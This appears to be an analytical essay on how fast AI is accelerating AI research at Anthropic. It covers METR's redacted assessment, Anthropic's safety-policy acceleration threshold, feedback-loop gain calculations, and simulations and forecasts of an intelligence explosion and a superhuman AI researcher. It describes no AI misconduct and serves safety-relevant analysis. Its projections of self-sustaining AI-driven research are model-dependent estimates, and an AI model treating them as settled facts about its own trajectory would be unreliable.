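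According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's assessment took the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff for eleven weeks. METR interviewed about 15 Anthropic employees and reviewed data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and the use of AI. The benchmark scores covered unreleased models, but *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) points out that METR neither asked to try those models itself nor was given the chance.

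### A doubled pace of progress

Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, though a rate closer to 1.3 or 3 times as fast would not have surprised the team.

The main public evidence is AECI, Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Scores on it have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. The 95 per cent confidence interval is 1.5 to 2.8, but Brinsa notes that it covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. The result also depends on how the index scales task difficulty, because stretching the upper end of the scale makes recent gains look larger. When METR varied the assumptions about difficulty and other choices in the analysis, its estimates of the speed-up ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times, and most of the alternatives fitted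 the data about equally well.

When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. Bot Mutiny gives METR's two possible explanations. The index may have underrated Anthropic's earlier models, or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do. Anthropic's progress may also have been unusually slow before late 2025. If its rate in those months was 20 per cent below its longer-run average, the estimate of 1.9 would fall to about 1.5 when measured against that average.

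The unreleased models suggest a lasting change of pace rather than a single jump. Mowshowitz (2026) argues in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the public models alone could be read as showing one large step, at Claude Mythos, with the old rate of progress before and after it. Including the newer internal models makes that reading hard to defend and raises the estimate to 1.9, from about 1.7 in an earlier Anthropic system card.

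The rate of progress has nearly doubled before. Epoch AI found that the best score on its index began to rise 90 per cent faster in April 2024, around the time laboratories turned to reasoning models and reinforcement learning. AI systems did little AI research then, so an acceleration of this size can have causes other than AI-assisted research. METR's baseline period starts in March 2024, so the newer acceleration comes on top of the older one.

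### How much of the acceleration came from AI

METR tentatively attributes about 80 per cent of the increase in Anthropic's pace to AI. Taken literally, if the pace rose from 1 to 1.9, AI added 0.72 and everything else added 0.18, so Anthropic would have moved at about 1.2 times its old pace without AI. METR thinks other factors played a large part in late 2025 and that AI had become the main factor by October 2026. It is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the increase.

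Anthropic staff disagreed about how much AI had contributed. One researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, but that they try far more of them with AI. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. METR also found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training, though researchers described early signs of such contributions.

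Ruling out training compute does not rule out experimental compute. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that a company whose researchers become more productive has a strong reason to give them more chips. The argument uses a formula from Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, in which software progress is proportional to

labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45.

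Suppose AI makes researchers three times as productive and the company triples their compute in response. Progress then triples, with a factor of 1.83 from labour and 1.64 from compute. On a logarithmic scale, AI accounts for 55 per cent of the increase and compute for 45 per cent. Applying that split to METR's 80 per cent attributes 44 per cent to AI itself and 36 per cent to the extra compute.

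The split assumes that another chip always costs the same. If each doubling of research compute raised the cost of the next chip about 2.5-fold, the company would add far fewer chips and AI's share would return to 80 per cent. Tadepalli considers that increase too steep, and in any case Anthropic's spending on compute was growing fourfold a year. But nobody outside the company knows how much of that spending went to experiments.

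This matters more for the loop gain than for METR's question. If Anthropic buys chips because AI has made its researchers more productive, those chips are part of a feedback loop, but it is the wider one that runs through the budget. With compute held fixed, self-sustaining acceleration has to come from AI's own share.

The same distinction limits METR's finding on bottlenecks. METR saw none that would obviously prevent further acceleration over the next year, according to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), and no strongly diminishing returns, according to Mowshowitz. A company that can keep buying chips may well see no shortage of experiments, but that wouldn't show how its research would go on a fixed cluster. Anthropic redacted METR's analysis of bottlenecks, so outsiders cannot tell whether it covered that case.

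### What Anthropic withheld

Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and METR states that Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic's reason was that the details could help other developers go faster. The redactions covered key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. METR added that much of this material had several plausible interpretations.

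Readers therefore have to rely on METR's judgement about AI's share of the acceleration. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models. One team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work. Halfway through, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its compute between capabilities and safety, before METR had reached any conclusion on it.

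### Anthropic's acceleration threshold

Anthropic's safety policy treats a doubling in the pace of progress as a warning sign. According to Cotra (2026), *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, the July 2026 version applies if Anthropic observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, and if the increase plausibly comes from AI rather than from compute or other inputs.

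Anthropic's public risk report of August 2026 put the speed-up below a factor of two. The private version, which METR read, was less definite. Its central estimate was just under two, and Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but still considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a speed-up of 1.97, and thought "roughly two" would have been more informative. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's mid-July models was low, but considered it plausible that the models had already crossed the early warning threshold.

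Anthropic said in its first filing for its stock-market listing that it might "imminently meet" the threshold. On 10 November, five days after METR's assessment, the company announced in an amended filing that it had done so. It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected of future models, not on anything it had observed in current ones. The policy's wording allows expectations to count, but relying on them makes the announcement partly a forecast. Cotra reads METR's figures as showing that observed progress had already crossed the threshold.

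### How much faster the researchers must be working

If AI has doubled the overall pace, it must have sped up the researchers much more than twofold. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the unredacted version, estimates their speedup in three steps.

**From capabilities to algorithms.** Effective compute grows at the sum of two rates, one for algorithmic efficiency and one for training compute. If each contributes 1 unit a year, the total is 2. Doubling the total to 4 while training compute still contributes 1 requires 3 from algorithms, so algorithms have to improve three times as fast. If training compute had contributed half as much as algorithms, the factor would be 2.5. Cotra considers 2.5 to 3 reasonable, then widens the range to 2 to 3 because the size of the acceleration and AI's share of it are both uncertain. If algorithmic efficiency normally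 triples each year while training compute grows four- to fivefold, the factor is higher, at 3.3 to 3.5.

Cotra gives labour and experimental compute equal weight and an elasticity of substitution of one. If experimental compute stays on its earlier trend, research speed is then proportional to the square root of labour, so making algorithms improve two to three times as fast takes four to nine times as much labour. With Greenblatt's weight of 0.55 for labour, it takes 3.5 to 7.4 times as much. If labour's weight is a third, as estimated from OpenAI's spending shares, it takes 8 to 27 times as much.

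Faster progress uses up the easier improvements sooner, so keeping up the new pace takes more and more labour. Cotra guesses that the labour needed has grown about tenfold after several months, but calls this very uncertain.

Jones's equation shows how uncertain this last step is. The calculation below assumes that algorithms normally triple in efficiency each year. It sets λ to one because Cotra has faster researchers in mind, not more of them. The labour needed after six months at the higher speed is as follows.

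| Return to research, λ/β | Algorithms improving twice as fast | Algorithms improving three times as fast |
|---|---|---|
| No diminishing returns | 4 times | 9 times |
| 3 | 6 times | 19 times |
| 1 | 12 times | 81 times |

This range includes tenfold, but it is wide enough to include almost any other estimate. Cotra points out that the tenfold figure agrees with informal polls in which Anthropic's staff put their own speed-up at about 12-fold. Staff voted in those polls with emoji on the company's messaging system, and METR treated the results as very loose evidence.

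Tadepalli's argument would lower all these figures. If Anthropic increased experimental compute in proportion to AI's help, algorithms could improve three times as fast with only three times the labour, before allowing for new ideas becoming harder to find. The tenfold speed-up of researchers implied by METR's estimate therefore assumes that experimental compute stayed on trend, and nobody has published data on whether it did.

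Cotra's second step also bears on whether fixed compute stops the loop. If labour and compute have equal weights, an elasticity of substitution of 0.5 means that extra labour can at most double the speed of research. So if AI labour alone made algorithms improve 2.5 times as fast, the elasticity must be above 0.5. Extra chips for experiments would also invalidate this inference.

### What the companies' own figures measure

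Anthropic reported in *When AI builds itself* that its contributors were merging eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. In the third quarter, daily code per engineer was more than 45 times its 2024 level and Claude's share of the code had passed 90 per cent, according to a securities filing cited in Infobae's *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September* (2026).

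The share of code written by AI is of little further use as a measure, because it cannot go above 100 per cent. The share of research led by AI may be more useful. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from under 1 per cent in February. The estimate relied on ratings by Anthropic's own models, and people supervised the work. If AI had simply removed that share of people's work and left the rest unchanged, the team would get about 1.35 times as much done, so most of a tenfold speed-up would have to come from work that people still lead.

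OpenAI says the share of its research compute used for AI coding grew 100-fold in six months. This figure measures an input to research, not a result. Because a share cannot exceed 100 per cent, it must have started at 1 per cent or less, and it cannot keep growing at that rate indefinitely.

Thomas Kwa of METR tried to estimate how much research output would increase if researchers produced eight times as much code. Suppose researchers used to spend half their time coding and AI helps only with that. If coding and other work have equal weight and an elasticity of substitution of one, research output rises as the square root of the amount of code, so it would be about 2.8 times as high.

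The answer is nearly the same whether the two kinds of work are good or poor substitutes for each other. If they are poor substitutes, people move to other work once coding gets faster, so AI must have made an hour of coding about 23 times as productive to yield eight times the code. If they are good substitutes, people spend most of their time coding, and a factor of about five is enough. The two effects nearly cancel only because the increase is close to eightfold. Kwa's formulas give a much wider range for a 45-fold increase.

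| Elasticity of substitution between coding and other work | Uplift implied by 8 times the code | Uplift implied by 45 times the code |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.8 | 3.7 |
| 1 | 2.8 | 6.7 |
| 2 | 2.9 | 12.2 |

Under Cotra's formula, the three uplifts in the last column would make algorithms improve 1.9, 2.6 and 3.5 times as fast. All three are roughly compatible with METR's result, so the newer code figure does little to narrow the range.

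The larger difficulty is that a line of code may be worth less than it used to be. In METR's early 2025 trial, developers wrote between 1.2 and 2.6 times as much code per task when they could use AI. Kwa calculates that the uplift falls to about two if AI code is 1.8 times as long and AI helps most with low-stakes code. People also write code they wouldn't have bothered with before, such as code that diagrams a project's dependencies. Kwa's central estimate is an uplift of about 2.5 from coding agents alone.

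Others at METR disagree. One colleague thought Kwa had inferred too much from a single measure. If AI code is 1.5 times as long as it needs to be and half of it has very little value, the real increase is closer to 2.5-fold than eightfold, and the square root of that is about 1.6.

By Greenblatt's formula, an uplift of 2.8 would make research 1.8 times as fast, and doubling the pace would take an uplift of 3.5. That may explain how Anthropic could say in April 2026 that its acceleration was well short of a doubling while its engineers produced several times as much code.

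### Why a doubled pace does not reveal the gain

Suppose METR's estimate is right and AI caused all of the acceleration. The loop gain could still be well below one.

In the public-address system, a single cough dies away if the gain is below one. A steady hum behaves differently, because new sound enters the microphone all the time and adds to the returns from earlier sound. At a gain of 0.5 the hum settles at twice its original loudness and stays there. A laboratory whose staff and compute keep growing resembles the hum. In Jones's equation, if both grow at their old rates, algorithms eventually improve

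1 / (1 − G)

times as fast as they would without feedback. Algorithms that improve 2.5 to 3 times as fast, which Cotra's first step requires, correspond to a gain of 0.6 to 0.67. Such a laboratory would keep its faster pace for as long as its inputs kept growing, but it would not speed up any further. If staff and compute stopped growing, progress would slow down.

Even with growing inputs, the extra speed would fade if it came from one much better model whose successors raised research effort no further.

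If a loop's gain is above one, the pace of progress also doubles at some point before rising further. In a simplified version, growing staff and compute add 1 unit of progress in each model generation, and a loop with gain G adds G times the previous generation's progress.

| Model generations since the feedback began | Pace of algorithmic progress, gain 0.6 | Pace of algorithmic progress, gain 1.1 |
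|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 1 | 1.6 | 2.1 |
| 2 | 2.0 | 3.3 |
| 3 | 2.2 | 4.6 |
| 5 | 2.4 | 7.7 |
| 10 | 2.5 | 18.5 |

Both laboratories reach about double their starting pace, one after two generations and the other after one. Their successive increases shrink at a gain of 0.6 (0.6, 0.36, 0.22) and grow at a gain of 1.1 (1.1, 1.21, 1.33). The gain is the ratio of each increase to the one before it. Calculating it takes at least three measurements of the pace, and METR's public comparison has only two, from before and after October 2025.

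A few successively larger increases in the pace of research would not show that the gain has reached one either, because the gain may be changing. Suppose it rises from 0.2 to 0.5 and then to 0.7 as AI takes over more of the research. The pace rises from 1 to 1.2, 1.6 and 2.1, so the increases grow from 0.2 to 0.4 and 0.5 even though the gain stays below one. Faster growth in experimental compute could produce the same pattern.

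A company could remove most of this ambiguity by keeping one research group's staff and number of chips fixed for several model generations, while the group always worked on the company's latest algorithms with its latest model. If the group's rate of improvement fell with each new model, the gain would be below one, because the difficulty of finding ideas would be growing faster than AI's ability to find them. A rate that kept rising would mean a gain above one over those generations. A rise after a single new model could be luck, and an interval as wide as METR's 1.5 to 2.8 would be too wide to detect most changes from one generation to the next.

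Company records might allow a rougher version of the same test. It would need data on the algorithmic progress made with each successive model and on the staff and experimental compute used to achieve it. METR saw Anthropic's estimates of algorithmic progress, but Anthropic redacted them, along with other figures.

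## What calibrated models and forecasts say

Until a company publishes such records, outsiders can estimate the gain only by measuring its parts separately and multiplying them. Cunningham and colleagues do this with three factors:

G = return to research × rise in research effort per ECI point × 6.5.

Their return to research is 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research effort both roughly tripled each year. The 6.5 comes from Epoch AI's data on how scores rise with training compute. Using it for algorithms assumes that a gain in algorithmic efficiency raises scores as much as an equal gain in compute. If so, doubling algorithmic efficiency adds about 4.5 ECI points, and a tenfold improvement adds about 15.

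The gain therefore exceeds one if each ECI point raises research effort by more than 1/6.5, or about 15 per cent. Anthropic would have met this condition if the one-point increase from Claude Opus 4.7 to Opus 4.8 had made research more than about 15 per cent more productive.

There is hardly any direct evidence on that middle factor. For a rough figure, Cunningham and colleagues take the fourfold uplift that Anthropic's staff reported in April 2026 and assume that AI gave no uplift in February 2025 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which scores 16 points less than Opus 4.8. A fourfold rise over 16 points is about 9 per cent per point, so

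G = 1 × 0.087 × 6.5 = 0.56.

A doubling of algorithmic efficiency raises research effort by 48 per cent, which eventually brings a further 0.56 doublings. For each doubling to bring another full doubling, a gain of one, the uplift over those 16 points would have had to be nearly twelvefold. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the loop cannot yet sustain its own acceleration but is probably getting stronger.

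### Changing one input at a time

Cunningham and colleagues calculate only the central case. The table shows the gains from changing one value at a time in their formula, which are simple arithmetic, not results from their paper.

| Input changed | Central value | New value | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly growth in algorithmic efficiency | 3-fold | 1.5-fold | 0.21 |
| | | 2.5-fold | 0.47 |
| | | 10-fold | 1.18 |
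| Yearly growth in research effort | 3-fold | 2-fold | 0.89 |
| | | 4-fold | 0.45 |
| Researchers' uplift over 16 points | 4-fold | 2-fold | 0.28 |
| Labour's weight in research effort | 1 | ½ | 0.28 |

Published estimates of algorithmic progress range from 1.5-fold to tenfold a year, so the choice of estimate alone can put the feedback loop's gain above or below one.

The tenfold case is less favourable than it looks because its inputs constrain each other. With a factor of 6.5, the best models' recent improvement of 14 ECI points a year corresponds to effective compute growing 8.6-fold a year. Tenfold algorithmic progress alone would exceed that, leaving no room for growth in training compute. Training compute may have hardly grown, but if it grew 4.5-fold a year, the factor would have to be about 3.7 instead of 6.5, and the gain would be 0.67.

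### Repeating the calculation with newer reports

By the autumn of 2026, Anthropic's staff were reporting an uplift of about 12-fold, according to Cotra. Anthropic has not published Epoch scores for the internal models they were using. METR's chart of Anthropic's index shows a recent trend of about 29 points a year, according to a forum comment in *dprkay's Shortform* (2026). At that rate, models would have gained about 14.5 points in the six months after the poll that found a fourfold uplift, compared with 7 at Epoch AI's rate of 14 points a year.

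| Change in reported uplift | ECI points | Rise per point | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| None to 4-fold, Anthropic | 16 | 9% | 0.56 |
| 4- to 12-fold, Anthropic's index | 14.5 | 8% | 0.49 |
| 4- to 12-fold, Epoch AI's trend | 7 | 16% | 1.02 |
| 1.3- to 2-fold, METR's survey of technical workers | 14 | 3% | 0.20 |

The second row matches the staff's reports better than the third does, because Anthropic's index covers its internal models. But the 6.5 comes from Epoch AI's index, and the scale cancels out only if both factors use the same one. If a point on Anthropic's index represents a smaller improvement than a point on Epoch AI's, 0.49 is too low.

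Several other errors have a known direction:

- **Self-reports probably make the gain look too high.** Both the fourfold and the 12-fold figure come from staff polls.
- **Uplift overstates the rise in total research effort.** It describes people's work, while experiments also need compute. If labour has half the weight, every gain in the table halves.
- **The starting point may make the gain look too low.** AI tools slowed developers down in METR's early 2025 trial. If tasks took 20 per cent longer with AI in February 2025, the first row's gain rises to 0.64.
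- **Averages hide recent change.** If most of the uplift came with the last few points, the current gain is higher than the average over all 16.
- **The formula leaves out a second loop.** AI can also make models cheaper to run, so that the same chips support more AI researchers. This adds to the gain, but Cunningham and colleagues think the effect is weak at present, because agents in METR's NanoGPT test ran out of improvements after a few thousand dollars.

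The 9 per cent slope contains another error, whose direction is unclear. The fourfold uplift came from people using Claude Mythos Preview, but the 16-point difference is measured up to Opus 4.8's score. The slope estimate is too high if Mythos Preview scored higher than Opus 4.8, and too low if it scored lower.

Scale-dependent algorithms could also make the gain look too high, since some of their benefit would disappear if training compute stopped growing. Davidson (2026) argues in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* that this is a small problem if companies measure algorithmic progress every few months, as he guesses they do. Training runs grow little in that time. This argument applies less well to Cunningham and colleagues' calculation, because its threefold rate comes from models released over 11 years.

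Their paper also suggests a method that needs no surveys. A company can get more research from AI by using a better model or by running more copies of the old one. Estimates by Villalobos and Atkinson imply that one ECI point is equivalent to 15 to 30 per cent more inference compute. Multiplying this by inference's share of research spending gives the rise in total effort. Companies haven't published that share, but if it is a tenth, the gain is only 0.1 to 0.2. Even at the upper estimate, the share would have to exceed half for the gain to be above one. The estimates are old and combine studies of different tasks, so the method is more useful as a reason to ask companies for the share than as a rival measurement.

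### Simulating what happens after full automation

A gain of 0.56 describes AI that still does only part of the research. Davidson and Houlden start their simulation later, when a company replaces every researcher with 30 sped-up AI copies and keeps its compute fixed. They ran the simulation many times, drawing three main inputs from wide ranges:

| Input | Range | Median given |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate speed-up of software progress | 2- to 32-fold | 8-fold |
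| Return to research after the speed-up | 0.4 to 3.6 | 1.2 |
| Room for further software improvement | 6 to 16 factors of ten | – |

The return already includes the slowdown from fixed experimental compute, so it equals the loop gain at the start of each run, before the gain begins to fall.

In about 60 per cent of the runs, more than three years' worth of AI progress happens in one year, and in about 20 per cent, more than ten years' worth does. In about 40 per cent, three years' worth happens within four months. A year's worth of progress is measured at the recent rate, from software and hardware combined. Davidson and Houlden attribute half of that progress to software, so three years of overall progress requires six years' worth of software progress.

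This result is separate from their estimate of a 60 per cent chance that the return exceeds one. If the initial speed-up is eightfold, the gain starts at 0.9 and there are ten factors of ten left to find, then under their central assumption about crowding, three years of progress takes about 11 months. Progress slows throughout, but it starts so fast that the slowdown has little effect within the year.

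Fitting ten years of progress into one year is harder. It typically requires more than ten orders of magnitude of remaining room for improvement and a gain that stays high until software is close to its limit. Davidson and Houlden think 30-fold progress over a whole year would require a major change in how AI works.

The room for improvement is the model's least certain input. Training could become an estimated 10,000 times as efficient before it matched human learning, and the rest of the range is largely guesswork about how far AI could go beyond that. The model also assumes that labour and experimental compute have an elasticity of substitution of one, so compute never sets a ceiling, and it includes no pauses for safety checks or legal review. Its assumption of fixed compute is cautious, though, since a company would probably keep buying chips.

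### Efficiency and capability as separate limits

Davidson and Houlden treat better AI as more research labour. In such a model, enough weak researchers can replace any strong one. Tadepalli finds this implausible. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* instead divides research into tasks. Capability is the share of tasks that AI can do at all, and efficiency is how much work AI does on those tasks per unit of inference compute.

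A self-sustaining acceleration needs both to improve fast enough. If only efficiency improves, AI does its own tasks ever faster while people hold up the rest. If only capability improves, the same chips have to cover more and more tasks, and the amount of AI labour does not grow. The condition is

efficiency return > 1 and capability return > 1,

and in the long run the smaller return determines whether growth speeds up or slows down.

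The efficiency return is a ratio of two growth rates, as in earlier estimates of the return to research. Tadepalli estimates that efficiency grew 2.5-fold a year and research staff 2.4-fold, which gives a return of 1.07.

Estimating the capability return takes more steps because nobody has a list of all the tasks in AI research. Tadepalli uses METR's time horizon, which has doubled every 131 days since 2023, and attributes 46 per cent of that growth to software. Judging by the lengths of METR's test tasks, each doubling of the horizon automates about 60 per cent of the work that only people could do before. Combining these figures with the growth in research staff and the extent to which the remaining human tasks delay the others gives a capability return of 3.45.

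Tadepalli then drew the inputs at random 200,000 times:

| Result | Share of draws |
|---|---|
| Both returns above one: self-sustaining acceleration | 49% |
| Only the capability return above one | 37% |
| Only the efficiency return above one | 7% |
| Neither above one | 7% |

Efficiency had the lower return in 80 per cent of draws. The 49 per cent figure depends on input ranges chosen to cover the published evidence, so it is not a probability of an explosion, as Tadepalli points out.

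Efficiency growth is again the most important input. Knowing it exactly would remove 45 per cent of the uncertainty about the outcome, compared with 24 per cent for all the other inputs together. An explosion occurred in none of the draws in the slowest fifth of efficiency growth and in 85 per cent of those in the fastest fifth. Tadepalli's estimate pools four sources that give widely different values. The price of running open models at a fixed level of performance implies a return of 1.36, while progress that does not depend on scale implies 0.1.

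The 80 per cent figure makes the finding that capability is the stronger channel look more secure than it is. The finding depends on the assumptions that AI research consists of tasks like those in METR's tests and that AI can do every task shorter than its time horizon. If choosing a research direction is hard for reasons other than length, the human share will shrink more slowly than in the model. The model also never reaches full automation, and it counts better-than-human judgement only as a gain in efficiency.

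### Forecasts of faster progress

Forecasters can consider evidence that a model leaves out, but their numbers are judgements. In August 2025, METR (2025) published a pilot survey, conducted with the Forecasting Research Institute, of eight experts on AI forecasting and ten superforecasters, who have outstanding records of predicting world events. Respondents estimated the chance that effective compute would grow at least as much in some two-year period before 2029 as it had in the six years from 2018 to 2024, a threefold acceleration. The median estimate was 20 per cent among experts and 8 per cent among superforecasters.

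When asked to assume that AI outperformed people on month-long, open-ended research projects, the two groups gave closer forecasts, with medians of 20.5 per cent for the experts and 18 per cent for the superforecasters. If an expert panel agreed that AI could replace human researchers, the experts thought a threefold acceleration more likely than not, but some superforecasters remained much more sceptical. The disagreement was therefore partly about how much automation would speed up progress, as well as when it would come. The medians could easily have been different, because there were so few participants and their answers sometimes differed by several factors of ten.

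The acceleration at Anthropic that METR reported in November 2026 does not settle the question. A doubled pace produces four years of progress in two years, but the question requires six years of progress in that time. Even a threefold acceleration would not by itself imply a feedback gain above one.

The boldest recent forecast comes from the AI Futures Project, which wrote the *AI 2027* scenario. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) predict that a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027 unless companies or governments deliberately slow AI down. They define this as AI that a company would choose over a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI. They also give a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

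Their main evidence is METR's assessment, which they interpret as showing that AI has made progress 1.7 times as fast. Even in their most aggressive forecast three months earlier, the chance of this happening by November 2026 was less than 4 per cent. They therefore kept only the simulated futures in which it did happen, and in those the median arrival date for the superhuman researcher is February 2027. If they also require a speed-up of 1.2 in May 2026, the dates are later, because this rules out many of the fastest-growing futures.

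This procedure relies on a part of the model that its makers had recently considered very unlikely, so an error in METR's estimate, or in how the model behaves in extreme cases, could change the date greatly. The group has also revised its dates in the other direction. According to *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), better modelling of automated research had made its median date for fully automated coding three to five years later.

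The group also used simpler methods, which mostly give dates between mid-2027 and mid-2028. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) had described one of these in August, in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*. Kokotajlo's median estimates were that AI made coding twice as fast, that the extra speed doubled every five months, and that full automation of coding corresponded to a 20-fold uplift. The extra speed, measured as a multiple of the speed without AI, therefore had to grow from 1 to 19. That takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, which gave a date of May 2028. This method needs no assumption about the loop gain.

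Davidson distinguishes the claim that AI will be able to do AI research by 2027 from the claim that progress will accelerate afterwards. He treats METR's report as strong evidence that full automation is near, but only moderate evidence for an intelligence explosion. *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027* (Tadepalli, 2026) adds that an AI that excels at AI research might still lack the data to master other fields, and that METR's report is not evidence either way on this point.

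### The assumption that separates the results

Much of the disagreement about the gain is over how much research progress extra labour adds when experimental compute stays fixed. The next table shows what happens if labour and experimental compute contribute equally to research and have grown at about the same rate.

| Calculation | Gain or return as published | With equal credit for experimental compute |
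|---|---|---|
| Cunningham and colleagues, AI in 2026 | 0.56 | 0.28 |
| Davidson and Houlden, full automation | 1.2 | 0.8 |
| Tadepalli, efficiency return | 1.07 | 0.54 |

The published figures differ because they describe different stages of automation, but both figures that exceed one fall below it when compute is given equal credit. Davidson and Houlden already make a smaller deduction for fixed compute, while Tadepalli makes none. The table's deduction is too large if labour can increasingly replace experiments, and too small if useful experiments must grow with the frontier.

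For AI that still does only part of the research, the other open question is whether each ECI point adds more to research than the one before. Lifland and colleagues argue that it must. Extending that trend, they forecast a superhuman AI researcher in July or December 2027, depending on how much AI was already helping a year ago. The staff reports from Anthropic support their claim only when models are measured on Epoch AI's scale, where the gain per point rose from 9 to 16 per cent. On Anthropic's own index the gain stayed at 8 or 9 per cent, which would mean that research sped up because models improved faster, and that each improvement added no more to research than before.
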